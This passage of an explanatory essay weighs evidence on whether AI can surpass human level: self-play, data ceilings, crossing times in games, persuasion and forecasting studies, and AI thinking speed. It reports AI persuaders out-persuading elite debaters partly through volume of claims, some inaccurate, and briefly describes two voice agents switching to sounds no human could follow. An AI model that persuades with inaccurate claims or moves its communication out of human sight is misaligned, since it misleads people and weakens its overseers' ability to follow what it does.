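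Cunningham's first additional mechanism is that a computer may start with better assumptions about what patterns to expect. Imagine a model trained on centuries of astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it may give the astronomers' mistaken prediction, because that is how people answer such questions. If given the beginning of an observation instead, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it may complete the sentence correctly, because real observations follow the cycle. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way.

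The other is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain. Most people can recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. Developers can use that ability by training a model on people's ratings of its summaries. In one experiment that Cunningham cites, people preferred the model's summaries to human ones 70 per cent of the time. He warns that the human writers may not have been trying to produce what the raters wanted.

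Cunningham separates several standards for calling a machine superhuman. It might beat the average person, the best single person across a set of questions, or the best person on each question. A machine can meet the first two by averaging out errors and drawing on specialists. The third is closest to the standard the possible-minds argument relies on, and Cunningham thinks meeting it requires better starting assumptions, tacit knowledge or combining knowledge.

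On some tasks no machine could exceed human level, because people's judgement defines the right answer. If a sentence means whatever ordinary readers take it to mean, a machine can't understand it better than all of them do. Such a task has no headroom, meaning no gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance.

Imitation also has a weakness in long tasks. A model that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation its human examples never covered, where it is more likely to make another.

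### Learning from results

The objection from human data assumes that people supply the standard of success. In a game, the rules supply it.

According to Quanta Magazine (2017), researchers had early versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, copy 100,000 games by top amateurs before playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed every human player after three days, skipped the human games and learned only by playing against itself.

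1. A neural network looks at the board, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses the suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The system plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules decide who won.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of each game.
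5. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which find even better moves.

At each stage the network learns from a player slightly stronger than itself, and that player gets stronger whenever the network does. This process doesn't use human play, so it doesn't change when the program becomes better than people. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that the program had a rating of 5,185 after 40 days, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol.

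Quanta Magazine reports that AlphaGo Zero found advanced strategies that people had missed in thousands of years of playing Go. Abreu and colleagues left out this kind of skill discovery, and it shows that at least one machine learning method can go past human level. But this evidence comes from a game with exact rules, which a computer can practice millions of times.

Developers now train language models in a similar way on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model tries a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. Nobody needs to show the model a good solution, and the person who sets the problem need not be able to solve it. For example, anyone can multiply the primes 1,009 and 2,003 to get 2,021,027, and then ask which two primes produce it. Finding the primes takes much longer than checking them, and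 when they are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find them with an ordinary computer.

This kind of training needs the model to succeed occasionally. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten successes to learn from, but if it solves the problem once in a billion attempts, 10,000 will almost certainly produce none. Human text still matters because it gives the model enough ability to start succeeding.

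### Where checking is hard

Some results take too long to arrive. A program that marks an attempt in one second can mark 100,000 in about 28 hours, but if each attempt is a new drug that needs a three-year clinical trial, nobody could run 100,000 trials. Other results are hard to interpret. A city that adopts a new transport plan may do well for unrelated reasons, and it can't go back and try a different plan.

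For a legal argument or a novel, developers can fall back on human ratings. The limit is then what people can recognise as good rather than what they can write, and it may be a lot higher. Beyond that limit, raters can't reliably judge the work, which is also a problem in oversight. If AI assistants can help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, as Shah and colleagues hope, the limit will rise again.

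Skills learned on problems with checkable answers might also carry over to other problems. The research group Forethought describes this transfer as still fairly limited. It notes that there is plenty of data on writing code but much less that demonstrates good research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing.

So premise 3 is much better supported for mathematics and programming than for work whose quality nobody can measure.

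### What happens when the human examples run out

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best training data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. A skilled student's worked solution is below this ceiling, and one by a future superintelligence would be above it.

So far, developers have improved their training data by bringing it closer to this ceiling. They first filtered out poor text. More recently they have paid experts to demonstrate their work, and OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Other companies turn complex existing software into exercises in which an AI has to reproduce it. All of these methods draw on skill that people already have, so to go past the ceiling, AI systems will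 have to create better examples themselves.

Forethought gives two reasons to think that training methods that reach human level can go past it. First, a system that thinks about a problem for a long time can produce a better answer than it would give quickly, and developers can then train the next system to give that better answer straight away. Second, setting hard problems and checking the answers is easier than solving them. Forethought says human experts already build exercises that produce data above human level.

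Creating examples takes more resources than collecting them, so Forethought expects progress to slow at this point, but not to stop. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 4 months. If the lack of human examples makes each one take 50 per cent longer, they will take 18, 12 and 6 months. Progress is slower overall, but each improvement still takes less time than the one before.

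The calculation assumes that the handicap stays the same. If it rose from 50 to 150 and then 500 per cent, the three steps would take 18, 20 and 24 months, so progress would slow with each step. That would count against Forethought's main claim, which is about accelerating progress, but like Thorstad's rising research costs, it wouldn't by itself stop AI at human level.

Forethought describes a second problem, which it calls a paradigm tax. Today's models handle current AI techniques well because their training data includes millions of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs that use them. If an AI invents a new technique, the next model will have no such material to train on. Current models need far more examples than a person does to learn a new idea, so the AI could match human researchers on the old techniques and fall behind them on its own inventions. It could write the missing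 tutorials itself, but that would take time and computing power, and models often learn less well from AI-written text than from human text.

Forethought would be surprised if these problems together more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. This is a judgement, and Forethought admits that the idea of a ceiling is vague. One indirect check is whether progress has slowed in the many areas where data has already come close to the ceiling. If it hasn't, the effect is probably small. Forethought thinks this is plausible but doesn't measure it.

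Forethought is less confident about the period before AI matches human researchers. Shortages of good data already reduce the benefit of training larger models on text, and Forethought thinks they could significantly delay the automation of AI research. If so, a lack of data would hinder AI more before it reaches human level than once it gets there.

Forethought's distinction between a trained system and the method that trained it also supports Chalmers, because premise 3 is about methods. A network trained to play chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero, the learning algorithm that produced it, can learn both games. A trained system's knowledge may not extend to a new task even when the training method does.

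### Stopping by choice

Even if developers have an extendible method, one of Chalmers's defeaters could keep them from using it. Some defeaters are motivational, as when people decide that more capable AI would be bad. Others are situational, such as a nuclear war that destroys the factories. Chalmers admits that the line between an ability people can't use and one they never had is blurred. A shortage of money or chips could count as a defeater or as a lack of the ability.

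If a developer suspends training because it can't yet control its models, a chart of AI progress could look the same as if AI had reached a natural stopping point. Interpreting scores that level off near human ability therefore requires knowing whether developers were still trying to raise them, and whether developers are holding back finished models, in which case only the releases have stopped and the progress has already happened.

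People can also refuse to help AI improve at particular jobs. Forethought notes that many firms regard their data as their main advantage over competitors, and that companies selling AI to them now promise never to train on it. If those firms kept refusing, AI might stay below the level of their best employees because it had not been trained on their work. Forethought expects most of them to give in eventually. An AI company could offer to train a system for one firm's exclusive use, and once a firm in a competitive industry accepted, the others would find it hard to keep refusing.

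The same pressure applies to a pause. If one developer stops and its rivals carry on, premise 4 still holds for the field, though not for that developer.

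## What happened at tasks where machines reached human level

Machines reached human level at some tasks years ago, so we can look at what happened next. If they had tended to stop within the human range, we would have reason to doubt premise 3. How long they took to cross that range is a separate question, and it affects how much warning people would get.

### From beginner to best

In 2020, AI Impacts collected, for each of several tasks, the year a machine first did as well as a human beginner and the year a machine first matched or passed the best human performance on record.

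| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| English draughts (checkers) | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates are approximate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting date from a chart by Moravec, who gave a 1957 program a beginner's rating of about 800 without citing a source. Its end date is 2006, when a program called Rybka was rated 2902 and Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated human, was rated 2851. AI Impacts didn't choose 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, because winning one match doesn't show that a player is stronger overall.

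*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) has only informed guesses about the early programs, which seldom played in human tournaments. The end date for draughts favors the machine. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title when he withdrew because of pancreatic cancer.

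The three years for ImageNet are not really comparable with the decades for board games, because an untrained adult has already spent a lifetime recognising objects and mostly has to learn the names of unfamiliar categories, whereas an untrained Go player starts from nothing. Programs in the ImageNet test get five guesses at what each photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its beginner level on five people who tried the test, of whom the median got 19 per cent wrong. It based its top level on a single annotator who had practised on a few hundred images and got 5.1 per cent wrong. The best program's error rate fell from 15.3 per cent in 2012 to 4.5 per cent in 2015, but image classifiers had already taken at least 14 years to reach the level of the untrained adult.

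In each of these cases, machines kept improving after they matched the best people. The figures are clearest for chess, where the best program's rating rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and by about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020, when it reached 3558. The 1957 rating is too uncertain for us to conclude much from the similarity of the two rates, but the second rate would have been close to zero if human level had been a natural stopping point. In Go, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a newer version could win 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten him.

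However, like MIRI's track record, a list of crossing times is a biased sample, because it leaves out any task at which AI got stuck inside the human range. Robotic handling of objects may have been one such task when AI Impacts wrote its earlier survey of the human range. AI Impacts had the impression that robots were at the slow, fumbling end of that range for some tasks and that nobody expected them to reach normal human ability soon.

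Another example is the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that doctors identify from photographs. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, automated systems began just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it. So AI can spend a long time close to human level without stopping there. Researchers usually treat the pooled opinion of several experts as the right answer, so the scores can't show whether a program is better than the pool. A program can beat each expert by agreeing with the pool more often, but it loses marks if it sees something that all of them missed.

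### How Go took both thirty years and one

Grace's figure of over thirty years for Go differs from MIRI's single year because it covers a wider range of skill. Grace starts from someone who has just learned the rules, while MIRI counts only the professional range. Go programs spent most of the thirty years getting from beginner to weak professional. Grace notes that the top ratings also seem to be closer together than the lower ones, so the professional range may cover a smaller difference in skill, as well as having taken less time to cross.

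The quiz show *Jeopardy!* fits the same pattern. AI Impacts estimates that AI took two or three years to get from the level of the weaker champions to beating the best one, and at least a decade to cross the whole range. Diabetic retinopathy and chess don't fit it. AI spent ten years near the top of the human range at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, and in chess nine years passed between Deep Blue's match and the date when AI Impacts was willing to call a program superhuman. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years for AI to get from beginner to a high professional level at that video game.

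Which figure matters depends on when the observer starts paying attention. Someone who followed Go programs from the 1980s saw decades of slow improvement, but a professional who ignored them until they could compete with her had about a year before they surpassed her. An employer who compares software only with trained staff could, like the professional, reasonably feel that the change came without warning.

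The decades count against Yudkowsky's drawing of the village idiot next to Einstein if the distance between them is meant to represent years of AI research. Premise 3 is unaffected because it isn't about speed.

### How much room a task leaves above people

How far a machine can surpass the best person at a task depends partly on how much room the task leaves for improvement. Noughts and crosses leaves none, because no machine can beat a careful ten-year-old at it.

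Draughts is a much harder game with the same limitation. In 2007, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his team worked out how either side can guarantee a draw from the starting position. A person who never made a losing mistake could therefore hold any opponent, however intelligent, to a draw. Tinsley came close to that standard, so a machine could be only slightly better than he was at avoiding defeat. A perfect program can still do better than he did at beating weaker players, because the solution only guarantees a draw, and winning also depends on luring opponents into mistakes.

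Chess has a lot more headroom, and the Elo rating system gives an idea of how much. It predicts the share of the points a player will take from an opponent, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

The highest chess rating any person has held is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Suppose he plays an engine rated 3643, somewhat above the 3558 of the best program in July 2020.

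1. The difference in ratings is 3643 − 2882 = 761 points.
2. Dividing by 400 gives about 1.90, and 10 to the power of −1.90 is about 0.0125.
3. The engine's expected score is 1 / 1.0125, or about 98.8 per cent.

In a hundred games, Carlsen would get two or three draws and probably no wins. By the same formula, he would take 98.8 per cent of the points against a player rated 2121, just below the 2200 that AI Impacts gives as professional level.

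The weakness of this calculation is that the two ratings come from separate pools of players. The formula uses only differences, so adding 200 points to everyone in a pool would change no prediction within it. Carlsen earned his rating against people, engines earn theirs mostly against one another, and nothing sets the two scales to the same zero point. The problem shows in the lists that Banks (2026) posted for a group of engine testers in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, where the engine Stockfish 18 was rated 4093 for one chess variant and 3829 for another. Even if the engine's 3643 were too high by the same 264 points, its expected score against Carlsen would still be about 95 per cent.

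Chess performance must have an upper bound, because chess is a finite game, but AI Impacts knows of no particular one, and nobody knows how far the best engines are from perfect play. Human level has also risen. Carlsen has called the program AlphaZero his hero, and AI Impacts thinks his record is probably higher than it would have been if players couldn't learn from machines.

### Tests that end at 100 per cent

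Most tests of language models resemble draughts more than chess, because a score can't go above 100 per cent. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems with known answers, shows how quickly AI systems can approach that limit. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of the problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. It then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

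The two scores come from slightly different tests. The original tier had 50 problems and the later one had 43, after Epoch corrected errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42 per cent of the original tier's problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent on the whole tier would have been only about 9 per cent on the sound problems. The corrections therefore explain very little of the rise over those fourteen months.

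The rise is still weak evidence about what lies above human level. Each problem's author already knew the answer, so a perfect score means matching what mathematicians had collectively worked out. A system that could barely solve the hardest problem and one that could solve much harder ones would both score 100 per cent. It is also unclear when AI left the human range on this test. The problems come from so many fields that the best single mathematician would probably solve only some of them, in which case AI passed that person well before reaching 97.6 per cent.

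Problems that nobody has solved don't have this ceiling. Epoch has assembled 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved 2 of them on a fixed budget, and 5 if every reported attempt is counted, regardless of cost.

No person was known to have solved any of the 68 open problems when Epoch chose them, so the human score on the set was zero. AI solved two, or about 3 per cent. That is much lower than 97.6 per cent, but each success is something no person was known to have done, although not necessarily something no person could do. Erdős posed many problems, and some may have stayed open because few good mathematicians spent much time on them. The count of 5 also does not show how many attempts failed. These results are better evidence than FrontierMath that AI can produce new mathematics, but they are weak evidence about how much better than people it is.

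### A prediction that people are already near the limit

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that few real-world tasks leave as much room to improve on human performance as chess does. They think that on many tasks, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and people are already close to the best possible performance. They give forecasting and persuasion as examples and make a prediction about each.

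They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, which is much narrower than persuasion in general. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, describes its predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be, but the evidence from 2026 is more mixed.

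If they are right, AI could stay close to human level at these tasks forever without any failure of AI methods, because it would have almost no room to improve once it entered the human range. The conclusion of the possible-minds argument would then be false for these tasks.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people and about 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was an AI or a human. Other participants chatted with an AI about something non-political, so that the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

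| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

All 56 human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours using a coaching tool to practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. Across the first two experiments, no debater beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

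In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of their £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and 21p more after talking to the AI.

These results make it hard to believe that skilled people are near the limit of what a text conversation can do. But the AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters, some of the best in the world, disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive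 as accurate ones. The AI's lead without those limits is an example of the second strand of the possible-minds argument, in which a machine outperforms people without reasoning better than they do.

Most of the effect also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. That left the AI only 1.5 points ahead. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. These experiments show much less room to outperform humans at changing someone's mind for a year than for an afternoon.

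The setting also somewhat favoured the AI. Everyone typed to a stranger, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use prepared answers. People might do better in speech, or with friends and patients who already trust them. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople.

The experiments undermine the view that there is little room to improve on human persuasion, but they don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's specific prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. Agreeing with a policy isn't acting against one's interests. Giving away part of a bonus comes closer because it costs the giver money, but people who give a few pence to a children's charity may be glad they did. A proper test would measure how often an AI and a skilled swindler could get people to do something they would regret,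 and there are good reasons not to run it on real victims.

### Forecasting

Room for improvement is harder to see in forecasting, because even a perfect forecaster gets things wrong. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose an event really has a 90 per cent chance of happening and a perfect forecaster says 0.9. The score will be 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 once in ten, for an average of 0.09, which nobody could improve on without information that doesn't yet exist.

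In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, had a Brier score of 0.081 on the ForecastBench test, compared with 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Nobody knows whether 0.081 is close to the best possible score, because nobody knows how predictable the events were.

By July 2026 the gap had mostly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This does not show that they were equally good, because a noisy test may miss a real difference. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering later questions. It acknowledges that this adjustment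 becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters rarely updated their answers and worked largely alone, although experiments have shown that teams do better than individuals. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its objection is a good one and applies directly to a prediction specifically about teams.

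Some AI systems may be copying market prices. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether any forecaster did better than the price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. With that many, about 26 would appear to beat the price by luck alone at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and once Dominus allowed for this, none did. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. This result would be expected if there was little room to improve on the market price for those questions, but it could also mean that nobody has yet built a good enough forecaster.

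Competitions with live human opponents avoid the problem of the old baseline. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Luck could easily explain one AI at the top of a field that large, but it is a less plausible explanation for three in the top five.

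A forecaster's place in a tournament also depends partly on how many questions they answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in the spring Cup a bot run by Metaculus came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, and also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. All 32 entrants ahead of it were therefore in that group, and answering so many questions is much easier for a machine than for someone with a job. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

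Metaculus has run stricter contests, in which a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best bots answered the same questions. The human team scored higher in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although in one the margin could have been chance. In May 2026, Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead of every individual bot on its running leaderboard, where a straight-line projection showed simple bots catching up around June 2027. The specialised systems that did well in September gather more evidence and combine several models, so they could catch up sooner.

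Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore not failed yet. In about a year, AI went from clearly worse than the best individual forecasters to roughly level with them, which is faster than the Metaculus projection implied. But they predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with tools, and no contest has shown that it does. The prediction will be wrong if AI forecasters pull clearly ahead of such teams over the next few years. If they stay level while AI improves at everything else, that will be good evidence that forecasting has little room to improve on human performance.

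People seem to keep a clearer lead on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, such as whether the Democrats will win. The experts interviewed in the article think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, though they wouldn't guess how it compares with an average intelligent person. These questions may be difficult partly because the forecasts are hard to check. If the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened had they won, so people and machines can't learn much from their mistakes.

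## How much faster an AI could think and work

The second strand of the possible-minds argument relies heavily on speed, and its usual evidence is a comparison of neurons with transistors. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and MIRI says that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster. The numbers are about right, since ten million times 200 is 2 billion, and a modern AI chip runs at between one and two billion clock cycles a second. But this doesn't show that an AI could think ten million times faster than a person, because a thought is more than one neuron firing or one clock cycle.

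### From clock ticks to words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) estimated how long a model takes to write one token on Nvidia's A100, a chip whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second.

1. Most of the work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Even the smallest such multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or some 6,000 ticks, partly because the chip has to fetch the numbers from memory.
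2. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds, or 141,000 ticks.
3. A typical large model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen one after the other. That makes 200 multiplications, which take 20 milliseconds.
4. At 20 milliseconds a token, the model writes at most 50 tokens a second.

One token therefore takes about 28 million ticks, or 20 milliseconds, which is also the time between firings of a neuron that fires 50 times a second. This cancels the entire ten-million-fold advantage. The chip can work on many texts at once, but that doesn't finish any one of them sooner, because each token depends on the tokens before it.

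A model can run much faster than fifty tokens a second. If each multiplication took only the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second, though most of the chip would sit idle and each token would cost far more. By late 2024, very large chips from Cerebras were running Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B at about 2,100 tokens a second.

Nobody knows how much further this could go. An engineer who replied to Erdil thought that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in a model could run about a million times as fast as the brain, if someone paid for some 310,000 times as much silicon. Erdil answered that a chip with 10^15 of these circuits, about one per synapse in a brain, would cover 2 square kilometres. Because signals can't cross it faster than light, it could take only about 300,000 steps a second, 300 times the engineer's figure of a thousand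 for the brain. The engineer replied that designers would spread the circuits over thousands of smaller chips. Both estimates are speculative, but even a 300-fold speed-up would be very large.

### How models compare with people

A token of English text averages roughly three-quarters of a word, so 50 tokens a second is about 2,250 words a minute.

In a Finnish study cited by The New York Times (2024), 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 51 words a minute. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give 120 words a minute for an advanced typist and 160 for a talk that listeners can follow comfortably. People read non-fiction at 238 words a minute, according to Xie and Alanwar (2026) in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*.

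| Activity | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Average typing | 51 |
| Advanced typing | 120 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 |
| Reading non-fiction | 238 |
| A model at 50 tokens a second | 2,250 |
| A model at 2,100 tokens a second | 94,500 |

The slower model writes about 44 times as fast as an average person types and 9 times as fast as people read. Erdil's more cautious conversion gives 20 words a second, which is still about five times reading speed.

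He nevertheless concluded that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, enough to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But no person can use that capacity to write a thousand words in a second, and someone waiting for a document cares how soon it arrives.

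His better point is that a machine's speed advantage shrinks as tasks become more complex. Computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, but by his figures a language model writes only about 20 times faster than a quick typist. Developers can make a model faster by removing layers, but its answers get worse. He also thinks AI looks fast at everything it can do partly because people don't say it can do a task until it can do it in a reasonable time. In 1997, for example, chess programs on ordinary computers needed far more time than the best players to match them, and few people would have called that playing at champion level.

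Writing speed also leaves out the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. At 50 tokens a second, a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-word reply would spend nearly seven minutes on the reasoning. An average typist who already knew the answer could type it in four minutes, but if she needed a day to work it out, the model would finish much sooner. The fairest comparison is therefore the time from question to finished answer. By that measure, the AI in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues was far faster than the debaters.

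### Ten bits a second

Typing would be a poor measure of how fast people think if their minds worked much faster than their fingers. To test this, Zheng and Meister converted the speed of many activities into bits per second, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. An advanced typist produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

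They found similar rates in tasks where finger speed hardly matters. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits of information. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of 52 cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

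Zheng and Meister's table includes some faster activities, such as reading, at 28 to 45 bits a second, so 10 bits a second is a rough average rather than a strict limit. The senses send the brain far more, about a billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister regard the gap as unexplained. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist quoted by Scientific American, suspects that no amount of neural engineering will get conscious thought past that rate.

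The main published criticism is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. Xie and Alanwar report that Sauerbrei and Pruszynski think this control accounts for most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to walk or recover from a stumble would produce "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". The criticism therefore matters a great deal when comparing people with robots, but much less when comparing them with an AI that writes reports.

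The larger difficulty for the possible-minds argument is that ten bits a second is an estimate of how fast people turn information into action, which can't be converted into a speed of thought. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate includes only differences that change the outcome of a task, so a typist who presses the same key harder adds nothing to it. A judge who considers a case for a month and then chooses between guilty and not guilty produces at most one bit, but she may have done a great deal of thinking.

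Machines don't have to communicate at a human pace either. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents talked in English until each confirmed that the other was an AI. They then switched to modem-like sounds that no human could follow.

### Whether speed makes a mind better

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term *speed superintelligence* for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would get through a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours, though it might never have an idea that a person couldn't have.

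Vernor Vinge raised the best-known doubt in 1993, when he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. It presumably wouldn't. A dog wouldn't grasp what a prime number is even in a thousand years, because it can't write down what it has worked out and build on it.

With enough extra time, a mathematician can solve problems that she otherwise couldn't. Suppose she has a century for a problem on which her colleagues can spend only a year. She could learn three neighbouring fields, follow dozens of ideas to a dead end and still have time to invent the notation she needed. The history of mathematics gives this some support. Pierre de Fermat stated his Last Theorem around 1637, and nobody proved it until Andrew Wiles in the 1990s, using methods developed in between. The mathematicians who developed them presumably had no better brains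 than Fermat. But they were many people who approached the subject differently, and one mathematician working alone might spend most of her century on the same mistake.

Speed also improves results at any task with a deadline where more thinking helps, as it did for the accountant in her exam. Someone who loses a timed game to a chess program can't tell from the moves whether it won because of a better method or a faster processor.

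Vinge's dog is a good objection to the idea that speed can make up for any lack of ability, but it barely weakens the second strand of the possible-minds argument, which starts with an AI that reasons as well as a competent person. An AI that reasons well for ten minutes and then loses track of the problem is a harder case. The engineer who replied to Erdil in early 2024 saw no value in running the models of that time faster, since they would go badly wrong or get stuck in a loop within minutes. Models have since become much better at using extra time, and the better they are at this, the more they benefit from speed.

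### Amdahl's law

Thinking is rarely the whole of a project, so the bottlenecks that Thorstad describes in computer programs apply here too. The usual formula for them is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer scientist who made the point in 1967:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 12 months, 80 per cent of it thinking, and an AI does the thinking 100 times faster.

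1. The thinking used to take 9.6 months and now takes about three days.
2. The other work still takes 2.4 months.
3. The formula gives 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 1 / 0.208, so the project is about 4.8 times faster and takes two and a half months.

Speeding up the thinking further would barely shorten the project. Even if thinking took no time, the project would be only five times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
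|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |

The speedup depends mostly on how much of the work is thinking. A proof in pure mathematics might be in the bottom row, but a new vaccine certainly isn't, because cells take as long to divide and patients as long to recover however quickly the trial was planned. Builders need years to put up a chip factory, and a robot arm can't move a million times faster just because its controller runs that much faster. Regulators, managers and customers also have to approve things, and they read at 238 words a minute.

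### What happened to software

Writing software doesn't require a laboratory or factory, so it should be easier for AI to speed up than work that does. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

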